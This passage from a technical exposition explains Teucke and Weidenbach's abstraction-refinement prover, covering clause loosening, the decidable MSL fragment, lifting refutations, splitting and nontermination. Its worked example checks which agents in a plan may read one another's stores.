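Γ → E[x, x]   becomes   Γ, Γ′ → E[x, x′]
```

Γ′ is Γ with *x*′ in place of *x*. The own-store template → Reads(*x*, *x*) has no conditions to copy, so it becomes → Reads(*x*, *x*′), which lets every agent read every store.

Copying the conditions limits the damage. If only active agents read their own stores, the clause Active(x) → Reads(x, x) becomes

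```
Active(x), Active(x′) → Reads(x, x′)
```

Suppose *a* is the only active agent and a constraint forbids *a* from reading *b*'s store. The loosened clause still requires both agents to be active, so it raises no alarm, as it would without the second condition. However, this makes the clauses longer. If a condition mentions both *x* and *y*, and the right side contains *x* three times and *y* twice, the prover needs six copies of the condition to cover every pairing. The growth can be exponential, so the prover preprocesses extreme cases to avoid it.

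### Why a model carries back

Any model of the loosened clauses gives a model of the originals. The argument takes a few lines for each rule.

For Monadic, translate each true atom T(f(*s*, *t*)) back into P(*s*, *t*).

For Linear, the new clause is true in the model for all values of *x* and *x*′. When *x*′ equals *x*, the new clause is the original clause with its conditions written twice.

For Shallow, choose any values for the variables of the original clause and suppose that its conditions Γ are true. The second new clause then makes S(*t*) true. The first new clause holds for every *x*′, so it holds when *x*′ is *t*, and it makes E[*t*] true, as the original clause requires. (If the original clause has other alternatives on the right and one of them is true, the clause is satisfied anyway.)

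The prover can therefore undo its steps one at a time, then discard the predicates it introduced. The rewriting also terminates, because Monadic reduces the number of predicates with several arguments, Shallow reduces the depth of terms, and Linear reduces the number of repeated variables.

The reverse does not hold, as the two templates show. After one round of loosening, the prover gets these results for the operator's constraints:

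| Constraint | Own-store template | Sub-agent template |
|---|---|---|
| Agent a must not read b's store | false alarm | cleared |
| Agent b must not read the store of a's sub-agent | false alarm | false alarm |
| Suspended agent s must read nothing | true alarm | true alarm |
| No agent may read the store of a sub-agent it spawned | false alarm | true alarm |

The loosened own-store template raises an alarm every time. The sub-agent template does better on the first constraint because *b* is not a sub-agent and the loosened clauses still permit reading only the stores of sub-agents. Teucke proves a general version of this. Loosening drops equalities between variables, but in a smallest model of the loosened clauses, every true atom with an original predicate has the same arrangement of functions as an atom on the right of some original clause.

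### Why the decision procedure stops

The prover decides whether a set of MSL clauses is contradictory by saturating it, that is, by applying resolution until no step produces a new, non-redundant clause. The set is contradictory if the empty clause has appeared, and otherwise it has a model. The difficulty is ensuring that saturation ends.

Take a line of agents that alternate between writing and checking. Agent *a* is a writer and its sub-agent is not. An agent is a writer exactly when the sub-agent of its sub-agent is one. Apart from the names, this is an example from Teucke. Only one of its clauses lies outside the fragment, Writer(x) → Writer(spawn(spawn(x))), and the Shallow rule divides it into clauses 3 and 4 below without losing anything:

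```
1.  → Writer(a)
2.  Writer(spawn(a)) →
3.  S(y) → Writer(spawn(y))
4.  Writer(x) → S(spawn(x))
5.  Writer(spawn(spawn(x))) → Writer(x)
```

Plain resolution would combine clauses 1 and 4 to get S(spawn(*a*)), use clause 3 to get Writer(spawn(spawn(*a*))), and continue forever. The prover blocks this with a selection function, a rule that picks atoms on the left of a clause which the prover has to resolve away before it can use the right side. It selects

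1. atoms that contain a function or a constant;
2. if there are none, atoms whose variable does not occur on the right;
3. if there are none of those either, atoms whose variable is the entire argument of some atom on the right.

In clauses 2 and 5 the prover selects the atom on the left. In clauses 3 and 4 it selects nothing, because the variable on the left occurs inside a function on the right. When it selects nothing in a clause, it may resolve only on the largest atom there. Its ordering ranks S(spawn(*x*)) above Writer(*x*), so it can't combine clause 1 with the left side of clause 4, and the endless chain never starts.

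Clauses 3 and 2 give S(a) →. Clauses 3 and 5 give S(spawn(x)) → Writer(x). Combining that with clause 4 gives Writer(x) → Writer(x), which the prover discards because it is always true. No other clauses match, so the prover stops without deriving the empty clause.

Clauses 1, 3 and 4 now describe a model. Agent *a* is a writer, the sub-agent of anything in S is a writer, and the sub-agent of a writer is in S. These three rules describe infinitely many agents and work like a tree automaton, a finite machine that labels a term from the inside out. Teucke notes that iProver, the prover built on Inst-Gen, can never return this model and keeps generating new instances of the clauses.

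The proof that saturation always ends is based on the selection function. Every resolution step uses the right side of one clause to remove an atom from the left side of another.

If the removed atom contains a function, as in S(spawn(*t*)), the atoms that replace it apply to *t* or to variables, so their terms are shallower. Several shallower terms may replace one deep term, and several more may replace each of those, but the depth falls every time, so the process must end.

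Now suppose the atom contains only a variable. The prover's order for selecting atoms ensures that the left side of that clause contains no functions. After the step, every atom on the left applies to a variable or to one shared term containing a single function. A specification has finitely many predicates and functions, so only finitely many atoms have this form, not counting differences in variable names.

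A clause could still grow by collecting copies, as in S(x), S(y), S(z) →. This clause means the same as S(x) →, so the prover replaces it with the shorter clause, a step called condensation. Without the copies, only finitely many clauses are possible, so the prover runs out of new ones.

The argument depends on the right sides of clauses staying shallow and linear, which they might not if their atoms could share variables. For example, the two atoms in the clause `→ S(spawn(x)), Checker(x)` share *x*. Resolving it with `S(spawn(spawn(spawn(z)))) →` gives `→ Checker(spawn(spawn(z)))`, whose right side has one function nested inside another. The atoms on the right of an MSL clause share no variables, so unifying one of them with its partner leaves the others unchanged.

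### Splitting a clause in two

To remove a false alarm, the prover splits a clause into two cases, as it did earlier with → P(x, x). The next section explains how it picks the variable *x* to split on. The term *t* that separates the cases can contain variables of its own:

```
C   becomes   C with t in place of x
              C   where x ≠ t
```

The condition *x* ≠ *t* excludes *t* and every term obtained by filling in its variables. For instance, *x* ≠ f(*a*, *v*) excludes f(*a*, *b*), f(*a*, f(*b*, *b*)) and every other term that starts with f and has *a* as its first argument. Here *v* matches any term and is unrelated to the variables of the clause. Every value of *x* either matches *t* or does not, so the two new clauses together are equivalent to the old one.

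Without such conditions, the prover would have to list everything that is not *t*. Suppose a specification has the agents *a*, *b* and *s* and the function spawn, and the prover wants to split off the case where *x* is spawn(spawn(*a*)). The remaining cases are

```
a                   b                   s
spawn(a)            spawn(b)            spawn(s)
spawn(spawn(b))     spawn(spawn(s))     spawn(spawn(spawn(y)))
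```

That takes nine more clauses, whereas a condition needs one. The number of clauses grows with the depth of the term and the number of names in the specification. If an airline's specification named a thousand bookings, splitting off one would take at least 999 clauses for the others.

The term *t* has to be straight, which means that no variable occurs twice and each function has at most one argument that isn't a variable. For example, f(*x*, f(*a*, *y*)) is straight, but f(*x*, f(*a*, *b*)) is not. Teucke points out that straight terms are enough to tell apart any two different terms without variables, because the path from the outermost function to a place where they differ gives a straight term that matches only one of them. To separate f(*a*, *b*) from f(*a*, *a*), the prover can use f(*v*, *b*).

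Conditions of this form are called straight dismatching constraints, and they are quick to check. The prover has to check whether a clause's conditions permit any values, because it can delete a clause that permits none. This check is NP-hard for arbitrary terms. If the only values are true and false, for example, the condition f(*p*, *q*, *r*) ≠ f(false, true, false) means "*p* or not *q* or *r*", so a set of conditions could encode any propositional satisfiability problem. For straight terms, the check takes time proportional to the size of the conditions once the prover has sorted them.

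The rules that loosen clauses have to respect the conditions. Linear copies a condition to the new variable, and Shallow gives it to both new clauses. This is how refinement removes a false alarm for the sub-agent template, which appeared to let *b* read the store of *a*'s sub-agent. The prover splits the template at *x* = *a*, then loosens both parts:

```
S₁(x′) → Reads(a, x′)
→ S₁(spawn(a))
S₂(x′) → Reads(x, x′)     where x ≠ a
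→ S₂(spawn(x))            where x ≠ a
```

The first two clauses only let *a* read a store. The last two let *b* read the stores of sub-agents, but no longer the store of spawn(*a*), because spawn(*a*) is not in S₂. The alarm disappears and the prover finds a model.

MSL remains decidable with these constraints. Resolution never produces a condition deeper than the ones it started with, so only finitely many different conditions can occur and saturation still ends. The constraints don't let an author express anything new, since the author could always list the cases instead. But Teucke and Weidenbach note that using constraints can make the saturated set exponentially smaller.

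### The cost of a decision

A procedure that always stops may still take a very long time. Deciding an MSL set of Horn clauses is DEXPTIME-complete, which means a program can do it in exponential time, and every problem solvable in exponential time translates efficiently into this one. Teucke and Weidenbach credit the result to research on tree automata.

Weidenbach's original procedure could take doubly exponential time. Teucke describes the improvement that reduced this to singly exponential time. Suppose the left side of a clause contains Writer(*z*) and S(*z*), and *z* occurs nowhere else in the clause. These conditions can be satisfied exactly when some object is both a writer and in S. The prover can introduce a new symbol, *p*, to represent this fact and add the clause Writer(*z*), S(*z*) → *p*. It then replaces the two conditions with *p* wherever they occurred, instead of carrying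 them along in every clause it derives. The H1 prover of Goubault-Larrecq uses this technique, called ε-splitting.

The lower bound is unconditional, unlike many other hardness results, which depend on the Exponential Time Hypothesis, an assumption about how long propositional satisfiability takes to solve. Some problems solvable in exponential time provably have no polynomial-time algorithm, and a DEXPTIME-complete problem is at least as hard as any of them.

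When clauses have an "or" on the right, the termination proof shows that the procedure stops but not how soon. Allowing an "or" typically moves a class of clauses from a deterministic complexity class to the corresponding nondeterministic one, where a program can guess a solution and only has to check it. *Flat and One-Variable Clauses* gives the example of a related class, also from cryptographic protocols, whose Horn version is DEXPTIME-complete and whose general version is NEXPTIME-complete. MSL may well follow the same pattern, though the example does not prove it. All these bounds apply to a single round of the loop and depend on the size of the loosened clauses, which may already be much longer than the original ones.

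## When can a refutation of the simplified specification be lifted?

When the decision procedure derives a contradiction from the loosened clauses, the prover has to check whether it also follows from the original clauses. The answer depends only on which cases of each clause the refutation used.

### The cases a refutation uses

A ground instance of a clause replaces each variable with a variable-free term. For example, Reads(*s*, *b*) → is a ground instance of Reads(*s*, *y*) →. Teucke and Weidenbach define a conflicting core of a clause set as a finite, contradictory set of its ground instances. Every refutation yields a conflicting core, which the prover finds by working backwards from the empty clause to the original clauses, carrying the substitutions along.

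A core of the loosened clauses lifts if the prover can turn it into a core of the original clauses. The prover does this by undoing the loosening one step at a time, starting with the last. It can always undo a Monadic step, which only rewrites atoms. It can also undo any earlier split, because both parts of a split clause are instances of the whole. For each of the other two rules, it can undo a step only if a condition holds.

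The **linear** rule turns a clause such as → Reads(*x*, *x*) into → Reads(*x*, *x*′). The core lifts unchanged if every instance of the new clause in it is also an instance of the old one. In this check, the prover ignores repeated conditions, so Active(*s*), Active(*s*) → Reads(*s*, *s*) counts as an instance of Active(*x*) → Reads(*x*, *x*).

The **Shallow** rule replaces one clause with two, linked by a new predicate S. The original clauses don't contain S, so the prover has to remove it from the core. Wherever one clause in the core has S(*t*) on the right and another has the same S(*t*) on the left, the prover resolves the two. The core lifts if every resolvent is an instance of the original clause. The resolvents then replace all the clauses that contain S.

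The core is still contradictory after this replacement. To see why, suppose that some choice of true atoms satisfied the new core. We could then make S(*t*) true exactly when the old core has a clause Γ₂ → S(*t*) whose conditions are all true. This satisfies every clause of that form. It also satisfies every clause S(*t*), Γ₁ → E, because if S(*t*) and Γ₁ are true, then all the conditions of some resolvent are true, and that resolvent makes E true. The old core would therefore have a model, but it is contradictory. (The argument is much the same when there is an "or" on the right.)

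A lift-conflict is an instance or resolvent that makes a core fail one of these conditions. It has the shape of the original clause, except that some variable has two different values.

### Agents that read their own stores

After loosening, the own-store template raised an alarm against all four of the operator's constraints, including the one that forbids the suspended agent *s* to read anything:

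```
Original                Loosened
→ Reads(x, x)           → Reads(x, x′)
Reads(s, y) →           Reads(s, y) →
```

The refutation substitutes *s* for *x* but leaves *x*′ open, because the constraint forbids *s* to read any store at all. To get a core, the prover has to pick a value for *x*′. Here are the cores for *b* and for *s*:

```
x′ = b                  x′ = s
→ Reads(s, b)           → Reads(s, s)
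Reads(s, b) →           Reads(s, s) →
```

The core on the left does not lift, because Reads(*s*, *b*) is not an instance of Reads(*x*, *x*). The core on the right does lift, and the suspended agent actually reads its own store, so the operator should block the plan.

The prover can avoid an unlucky choice like *b* by leaving *x*′ as a variable until it undoes the Linear step, which forces *x*′ to equal *x*. This is why Teucke and Weidenbach's 2017 version of the method allows variables in cores.

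The constraint that *a* must not read *b*'s store leaves no such choice. This is the pair of clauses that introduced the loop, with Reads in place of P:

```
Round 1

Original                Loosened                Core
→ Reads(x, x)           → Reads(x, x′)          → Reads(a, b)
Reads(a, b) →           Reads(a, b) →           Reads(a, b) →
```

The lift-conflict is → Reads(*a*, *b*), so the prover splits the template at *x* = *a*, as before:

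```
Round 2

Original                         Loosened
→ Reads(a, a)                    → Reads(a, a)
→ Reads(x, x)   where x ≠ a      → Reads(x, x′)   where x ≠ a, x′ ≠ a
Reads(a, b) →                    Reads(a, b) →
```

The decision procedure now finds a model, which clears the plan. In this model, *a* reads only its own store, but all the other agents still read one another's, which is far more than the template allows. The prover has corrected the template only where the constraint required it.

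A refutation that fails to lift does not show that the plan is safe. Suppose that the stores of *a* and *b* each contain half of a password, so the operator forbids any plan under which agents read both:

```
Reads(y, a), Reads(z, b) →
```

The own-store template violates this constraint, because *a* reads *a*'s store and *b* reads *b*'s. But in the first round the prover might find a different refutation, in which *a* reads both stores:

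```
→ Reads(a, a)
→ Reads(a, b)
Reads(a, a), Reads(a, b) →
```

The second line is a lift-conflict, and the prover again splits the template at *x* = *a*. After that, *a* can no longer read *b*'s store, but the loosened clauses still let every other agent read it. The prover therefore finds another refutation, this time with *z* open, and choosing *b* for *z* gives a core that lifts:

```
→ Reads(a, a)
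→ Reads(b, b)
Reads(a, a), Reads(b, b) →
```

Teucke and Weidenbach use the same clauses, with P for Reads, to show that one loosened set can have both kinds of refutation.

### Agents that read their sub-agents' stores

The loosened sub-agent template raised a false alarm against the constraint that *b* must not read the store of *a*'s sub-agent:

```
Round 1

Original                     Loosened
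→ Reads(x, spawn(x))         S(x′) → Reads(x, x′)
                             → S(spawn(x))
Reads(b, spawn(a)) →         Reads(b, spawn(a)) →

Core
S(spawn(a)) → Reads(b, spawn(a))
→ S(spawn(a))
Reads(b, spawn(a)) →
```

Each line of the core is an instance of a loosened clause, and the problem appears only when the prover removes S. Resolving the first two lines gives → Reads(*b*, spawn(*a*)). For this to be an instance of the template, *x* would have to be both *b*, the reader, and *a*, the sub-agent's parent. The prover can split at either value. The previous section showed the clauses after a split at *a*, which removes the alarm. Splitting at *b* also removes the alarm, because it replaces S for *b* with a separate predicate that holds only for *b*'s own sub-agent.

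The sub-agent template does violate the constraint that no agent may read the store of a sub-agent it spawned. In that case the core for agent *a* is

```
S(spawn(a)) → Reads(a, spawn(a))
→ S(spawn(a))
Reads(a, spawn(a)) →
```

and the resolvent → Reads(*a*, spawn(*a*)) is an instance of the template, so the refutation lifts.

The condition for Shallow steps can also reject a real violation. An example from Teucke and Weidenbach carries over to agents that work on projects. Agents on the same project read the stores of each other's sub-agents. Agent *a* works on the red project, *c* on the blue one, and *b* on both. The operator forbids *a* and *c* from both reading the store of *b*'s sub-agent.

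```
Works(x, z), Works(y, z) → Reads(x, spawn(y))
→ Works(a, red)
→ Works(b, red)
→ Works(b, blue)
→ Works(c, blue)
Reads(a, spawn(b)), Reads(c, spawn(b)) →
```

The violation is real, since *a* gets access through the red project and *c* through the blue one. Suppose the Shallow rule divides the first clause like this:

```
S(x′), Works(x, z) → Reads(x, x′)
Works(y, z) → S(spawn(y))
```

The prover can now derive S(spawn(*b*)) from *b*'s work on either project, and it needs S(spawn(*b*)) for both *a* and *c*. If it resolves every possible pair, it also combines *a*'s work on the red project with *b*'s work on the blue one. The original clause doesn't allow this combination, so lifting fails.

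Teucke and Weidenbach suggest giving each pair of clauses that the refutation combines its own copy of S, so that the prover checks only those pairs. Even without this improvement, the prover would find a refutation that lifts by refining. Splitting the clause at *z* = red gives the two projects separate predicates, S₁ and S₂, and the refutation that uses S₁ for *a* and S₂ for *c* lifts. Splitting therefore helps confirm real violations as well as remove false alarms.

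### Choosing where to split

When the two conflicting values are *a* and *b*, the prover can simply split at one of them. With larger terms, a good choice can save many rounds. Suppose two agents can form a team, team(*x*, *y*), which counts as an agent and has its own store. The operator rules that a team with *a* as its second member must not read the store of a team with *b* as its second member:

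```
Reads(team(x, a), team(y, b)) →
```

The own-store template obeys this constraint, but loosening it raises an alarm for every choice of *x* and *y*. One of these alarms involves team(*a*, *a*) and team(*b*, *b*), which differ in both places. If the prover splits at team(*a*, *v*), where *v* can be any agent, it removes this alarm but not the one for team(*b*, *a*) and team(*b*, *b*), which have the same first member. If it splits at team(*v*, *a*) instead, it removes all of them:

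```
→ Reads(x, x)                       where x ≠ team(v, a)
→ Reads(team(x, a), team(x, a))
```

However the prover loosens these clauses, a team with *a* in second place can read only the stores of other such teams.

To find good terms, SPASS-AR modifies unification. Ordinary unification compares two terms from the outside in and stops at the first mismatch. The modified version continues and records a candidate term for every mismatch. The prover then chooses among the candidates using Teucke and Weidenbach's criteria, such as depth and size. For example, team(spawn(*a*), *a*) and team(spawn(*b*), *b*) yield the candidates team(spawn(*a*), *v*) and team(*v*, *a*), and the prover chooses the second because it is shorter. Where possible, it also avoids candidates that come from an occurrence conflict, in which a variable is compared with a term that contains it, such as *x* with spawn(*x*).

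Some conflicts need two splits. Suppose that team(*a*, *b*) must not read the store of any team whose two members are the same agent:

```
Reads(team(a, b), team(x, x)) →
```

If *x* is *a*, the two teams differ only in their second member. Otherwise, they already differ in their first. The prover therefore splits at team(*a*, *v*), and then splits the clause for those teams again:

```
→ Reads(x, x)                       where x ≠ team(a, v)
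→ Reads(team(a, x), team(a, x))     where x ≠ a
→ Reads(team(a, a), team(a, a))
```

Two terms can also match while their conditions rule out every value they could share. Suppose there are only four agents, *a*, *b*, *c* and *d*, and the operator forbids *c* and *d* to read the stores of *a* and *b*:

```
Reads(x, y) →     where x ≠ a, x ≠ b, y ≠ c, y ≠ d
```

If we ignore the conditions, Reads(*x*, *y*) matches the own-store template with *x* equal to *y*. With the conditions, *x* would have to differ from all four agents, so the refutation can't be lifted. Splitting *a* and *b* off from the template removes the alarm, because the loosened clause then lets *c* and *d* read only their own and each other's stores.

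If the modified unification finds no candidate, the prover fills the remaining variables with the smallest terms that the conditions allow, then splits at a place where the two resulting terms differ. This always produces a valid split, but in the worst case it removes only one ground refutation, and a very similar one may appear in the next round.

The clause may have been loosened in several steps, so the prover must also decide which version to split. If it splits an intermediate version, it loses the split when it goes back past that step, and may have to repeat it later. Teucke and Weidenbach recommend tracing the variable back and splitting the original clause, which makes the split permanent. The prover can do this because it records where each variable came from as it loosens the clause. Variables introduced by a Shallow step can't be traced back this way, but the prover can divide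 the clause so that they never cause a conflict.

### Lifting the proof instead of the core

A refutation can use the same derived clause many times, and the prover stores that clause only once. The core has to list every use with its own values, so it can be exponentially larger. Suppose every agent *x* has two sub-agents, left(*x*) and right(*x*). All agents finish stage 0, and an agent finishes any later stage if both its sub-agents have finished the stage before:

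```
→ Done₀(x)
Done₀(left(x)), Done₀(right(x)) → Done₁(x)
Done₁(left(x)), Done₁(right(x)) → Done₂(x)
   ...
Done₁₉(left(x)), Done₁₉(right(x)) → Done₂₀(x)
Done₂₀(a) →
```

The prover needs two resolution steps to derive → Done₁(*x*), two more to derive → Done₂(*x*), and so on. After 40 steps it has → Done₂₀(*x*), and one more step gives the contradiction. But the core has to include clauses about *a*, its two sub-agents, their four sub-agents, and so on for twenty generations. The proof has 41 steps, while the core contains 2²¹ clauses, or about two million.

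The first version of SPASS-AR built the core, which Teucke and Weidenbach found impractical in many examples. The current version repeats the proof with the original clauses in place of the loosened ones. Take a plan in which agents read their own stores and *a* sends *b* a copy of whatever it reads. The operator forbids anyone to receive a copy of *b*'s store. If Copied(*y*, *z*) means that *z* receives a copy of *y*'s store, the clauses are

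```
1.  → Reads(x, x)
2.  Reads(a, y) → Copied(y, b)
3.  Copied(b, z) →
```

The plan obeys the constraint because *a* copies only its own store. In the loosened clauses, *a* reads every store, including *b*'s. The table traces the refutation and the attempt to repeat it.

| Step | Loosened proof | Same step with the original template |
|---|---|---|
| Start with clause 1 | → Reads(x, x′) | → Reads(x, x) |
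| Resolve with clause 2 | → Copied(x′, b) | → Copied(a, b) |
| Resolve with clause 3 | empty clause | fails, since a is not b |

The first step causes the failure that appears in the last. To find the cause, the prover goes back up the loosened proof and fills in the value that the proof gave each variable. The last step set *x*′ to *b*, so the clause above it becomes → Copied(*b*, *b*). This doesn't match → Copied(*a*, *b*), the clause in the right-hand column, so the prover goes back another step. That step set *x* to *a*, which turns the template into → Reads(*a*, *b*). This is not an instance of → Reads(*x*, *x*), because *x* would have to be both *a* and *b*, so the prover has found the lift-conflict. In a larger proof, the prover checks at each step which of the two parent clauses contains the conflict, and follows only that one.

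A Shallow step is harder to undo in this way, because merging its two clauses would change the shape of the proof. The prover keeps them separate and instead gives S an extra argument for each variable the two clauses share. For the sub-agent template, this gives the lossless version from the previous section:

```
S(x′, x) → Reads(x, x′)
→ S(spawn(x), x)
```

These clauses lie outside the decidable fragment, but that doesn't matter here because the prover only repeats steps it has already found, without searching. For the constraint that *b* must not read the store of *a*'s sub-agent, the first step gives S(spawn(*a*), *b*) →. This cannot be resolved with → S(spawn(*x*), *x*), because the first argument requires *x* to be *a* and the second requires it to be *b*. Each Shallow step introduces its own predicate, so S also identifies the clause to split.

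### What the theorems guarantee

Any answer the loop gives is correct, however the prover chooses its refutations and splits. As the previous section showed, a model of the simplified clauses yields a model of the original clauses. If a refutation lifts, the original clauses are contradictory, because the lifted core consists of instances of them.

Showing that the loop eventually finds every derivable violation is harder and depends on two results already mentioned, one about refinement and one about lifting.

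Teucke and Weidenbach prove that finitely many splits permanently remove any single ground lift-conflict, no matter how the prover loosens the clauses afterwards or which core it finds.

Suppose that a variable *x* received the values *u* and *u*′. If the prover splits the clause at a term *t* that matches *u* but not *u*′, neither part can produce both values. One part has the condition *x* ≠ *t*, which loosening repeats for every copy of *x*, so none of them can be *u*. The other part has *t* in place of *x*, so every copy has the form of *t* and none can be *u*′.

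One split may not be enough, because the same ground clause can arise from the original in more than one way. In an example from Teucke and Weidenbach, the original clause is

```
P(x), P(y) → Q(f(x), g(f(x)))
```

The term f(*x*) occurs twice on the right. A Shallow step can extract either occurrence, and both choices can lead to the ground clause P(*a*) → S(f(*a*)). A split might rule out this clause for one occurrence but not the other. However, a given ground clause can arise in only finitely many ways, and each split removes at least one of them without adding any.

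The result covers one ground conflict at a time. A constraint with variables may have infinitely many conflicts, so the prover may never remove them all, even if it removes each one in finitely many steps.

The other result is that if the original clauses are contradictory, the loosened clauses have a core that lifts. Teucke and Weidenbach proved this in 2015 by starting with a core of the originals and loosening it. A Linear step is easy because every instance of → Reads(*x*, *x*), such as → Reads(*s*, *s*), is already an instance of → Reads(*x*, *x*′). For a Shallow step, they split each instance in two and give each resulting pair its own copy of S.

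The theorem is true only if the prover keeps the pairs apart when it lifts, which requires the separate copies. In the example with the red and blue projects, *a* and *c* both need S(spawn(*b*)), but *a* needs it from the red project and *c* from the blue one. With a single S, every core contains a forbidden combination, so no core passes the test for Shallow steps even though the violation is real.

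The 2015 proof covers a version of FO-AR that could not yet handle "or" directly. For the current version, Teucke and Weidenbach restate the theorem but only sketch its proof.

In 2015, Teucke and Weidenbach proposed that the prover go through the refutations in order of how deeply their terms are nested, to make sure it finds a core that lifts. The decision procedure generates only finitely many different clauses up to any given depth, so it eventually reaches a refutation that lifts. But this argument covers only the search of a single loosened clause set, without any refinement. For a loop that refines after each failure, the 2020 paper only remarks, as mentioned earlier, that the result about finitely many splits makes a fair strategy possible.

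The missing argument might go as follows. If the original clauses are contradictory, they have a core. Splitting a clause doesn't change its ground instances, so this core remains available after every refinement. Loosening it gives a core of the current loosened clauses, and the depth of its terms stays within some fixed limit *d*. If the prover always chooses a core whose terms are as shallow as possible, neither its choice nor any resulting lift-conflict exceeds depth *d*. Apart from the names of the S predicates, only finitely many conflicts are possible up to that depth, and finitely many splits remove each one permanently. After finitely many failures, the prover must therefore choose a core that lifts.

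SPASS-AR tries to lift whatever refutation the underlying prover, SPASS, returns, rather than searching in this order. That refutation may not be the shallowest, so the argument doesn't guarantee that SPASS-AR will find every derivable violation.

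## When does refinement go on forever, and how often does that happen?

If a plan violates a constraint, a prover that chooses its refutations fairly eventually finds the violation. If the plan is safe, the prover may run forever without proving it safe. For example, the own-store template, under which agents read only their own stores, obeys the operator's rule that no agent may read the store of a sub-agent it spawned, but FO-AR never proves this.

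### One generation deeper in every round

The prover starts by loosening the template as usual:

```
Round 1

Original                     Loosened
→ Reads(x, x)                → Reads(x, x′)
Reads(y, spawn(y)) →         Reads(y, spawn(y)) →

False alarm:  → Reads(a, spawn(a))
```

To lift this refutation, *x* would have to equal both *y* and spawn(*y*), which is impossible because spawn(*y*) always contains one more "spawn" than *y*. This is an occurrence conflict, so the prover falls back on the smallest agent, *a*, and looks for a term that distinguishes *a* from spawn(*a*). One such term is spawn(*v*), which matches every agent that another agent spawned.

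```
Round 2

Original
→ Reads(x, x)                    where x ≠ spawn(v)
→ Reads(spawn(x), spawn(x))
Reads(y, spawn(y)) →

Loosened
→ Reads(x, x′)                   where x ≠ spawn(v), x′ ≠ spawn(v)
→ Reads(spawn(x), spawn(x′))
Reads(y, spawn(y)) →

False alarm:  → Reads(spawn(a), spawn(spawn(a)))
```

(The Shallow rule would write the clause with nested terms as several clauses with the same effect.) Agent *a* can now read only the stores of agents that nobody spawned. But all sub-agents can read one another's stores, so *a*'s sub-agent can read the store of its own sub-agent. The conflict is again between a term and the same term with one more "spawn", and the prover splits the second clause in the same way. Below, spawn²(*x*) is short for spawn(spawn(*x*)).

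```
Round 3

Original
→ Reads(x, x)                    where x ≠ spawn(v)
→ Reads(spawn(x), spawn(x))      where x ≠ spawn(v)
→ Reads(spawn²(x), spawn²(x))
Reads(y, spawn(y)) →

Loosened
→ Reads(x, x′)                   where x ≠ spawn(v), x′ ≠ spawn(v)
→ Reads(spawn(x), spawn(x′))     where x ≠ spawn(v), x′ ≠ spawn(v)
→ Reads(spawn²(x), spawn²(x′))
Reads(y, spawn(y)) →

False alarm:  → Reads(spawn²(a), spawn³(a))
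```

Every later round looks the same, one generation deeper.

Choosing other terms to split on would not help. Loosening lets all the agents that a clause covers read one another's stores, so a false alarm remains as long as one clause covers two neighbours in the chain *a*, spawn(*a*), spawn²(*a*) and so on. A split at spawn³(*v*) separates only one pair of neighbours, spawn²(*a*) and spawn³(*a*). A split at a single agent, such as spawn³(*a*), separates that agent from its two neighbours. The chain has infinitely many pairs of neighbours, so no finite number of splits can separate them all.

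This is compatible with the theorem that finitely many splits permanently remove any single ground conflict. Each round removes one conflict for good, but the constraint has a conflict for every agent in the chain. A refutation that lifts would end the search, but a safe plan has none.

The rounds do achieve something. By round 3, the prover has ruled out violations by agents that nobody spawned and by their sub-agents. An operator who allows only three levels of spawning could therefore restrict the constraint to the agents that are still allowed to spawn:

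```
Reads(y, spawn(y)) →     where y ≠ spawn³(v)
```

With this condition, the loop finds a model in round 4.

The operator could also keep the constraint as it is and rewrite the template, labelling generations as alternately even and odd. If *a* is the only agent that nobody spawned, the clauses are

```
→ Even(a)
Even(x) → Odd(spawn(x))
Odd(x) → Even(spawn(x))
Even(x) → Reads(x, x)
Odd(x) → Reads(x, x)
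```

Every agent is in an even or an odd generation, so the agents read the same stores as before. When the prover loosens the last two clauses, it copies their conditions, and agents can then read only the stores of agents with the same label. An agent and its sub-agent never have the same label, so the prover finds a model in round 1. The decidable fragment can express a grouping that clears the plan, but refinement can't find it because the prover splits at terms, which describe the outermost layers of an agent's name, while the label depends on the whole name.

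### Separating an agent's own store from the others

Teucke and Weidenbach offer a partial repair that needs no help from the author. If the clauses make a relation hold between everything and itself, the prover replaces it with two new relations before starting. For the own-store template, these could be ReadsSame, for an agent that reads its own store, and ReadsOther, for an agent that reads someone else's.

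Teucke, Voigt and Weidenbach (2019), in *On the Expressivity and Applicability of Model Representation Formalisms*, give the rules for replacing each atom Reads(*s*, *t*):

1. If no substitution makes *s* and *t* equal, the atom becomes ReadsOther(*s*, *t*).
2. If some substitution does, the prover makes two copies of the clause. One copy has ReadsOther(*s*, *t*). The other has ReadsSame, with the substitution applied to the whole clause.
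3. The prover deletes any clause in which ReadsOther has the same term twice.

The template → Reads(*x*, *x*) becomes → ReadsSame(*x*, *x*), because the other copy falls under rule 3. The prover then loosens it to → ReadsSame(*x*, *x*′), which no longer matches any prohibition on reading another agent's store. All four of the operator's constraints now get the right answer in round 1:

| Constraint | After the replacement | Result |
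|---|---|---|
| Reads(a, b) → | ReadsOther(a, b) → | cleared |
| Reads(b, spawn(a)) → | ReadsOther(b, spawn(a)) → | cleared |
| Reads(s, y) → | ReadsSame(s, s) → and ReadsOther(s, y) → | true alarm |
| Reads(y, spawn(y)) → | ReadsOther(y, spawn(y)) → | cleared |

In the loosened model, ReadsSame still holds for every pair of agents. To turn it into a model of the original clauses, the prover keeps ReadsSame only for pairs of equal terms and ReadsOther only for pairs of different terms. Teucke and colleagues prove that the replacement never changes whether a clause set is satisfiable.

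Rule 2 can double the number of clauses for each atom it applies to, so a clause with many such atoms could become exponentially many clauses. Teucke and colleagues looked for cases of this in the TPTP (Thousands of Problems for Theorem Provers), a public library of logic problems, and found none. With the replacement, SPASS-AR solved more problems, including every one it had solved without the replacement.

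The repair works only when the trouble comes from a relation between a thing and itself. Suppose the operator uses the sub-agent template and forbids agents to reach down two generations:

```
→ Reads(x, spawn(x))
Reads(y, spawn(spawn(y))) →
```

The plan is safe. After loosening, every agent reads every sub-agent's store, and lifting the alarm would again require *x* to equal both *y* and spawn(*y*). Neither clause has an atom whose two terms could be equal, so the replacement only renames Reads to ReadsOther, and the loop runs forever as before.

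Teucke and colleagues give another example that the repair does not cover, a strict ordering in which everything has something after it. A chain of command among agents has this form:

```
Outranks(x, x) →
→ Outranks(x, spawn(x))
Outranks(x, y), Outranks(y, z) → Outranks(x, z)
```

No agent outranks itself, every agent outranks its sub-agent, and outranking is transitive. These three clauses are consistent, but they have only infinite models. After loosening, every agent outranks every sub-agent, so two sub-agents can outrank each other. By the third clause, each then outranks itself, contradicting the first. The loosening drops the fact that a sub-agent's name contains exactly one more "spawn" than its parent's. Teucke and Weidenbach wrote in 2020 that they had no solution that works in all cases. The only prover they knew of that could show these three clauses are satisfiable was the ordinary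 SPASS, which has special rules for transitive relations.

### What happened on 4,130 problems

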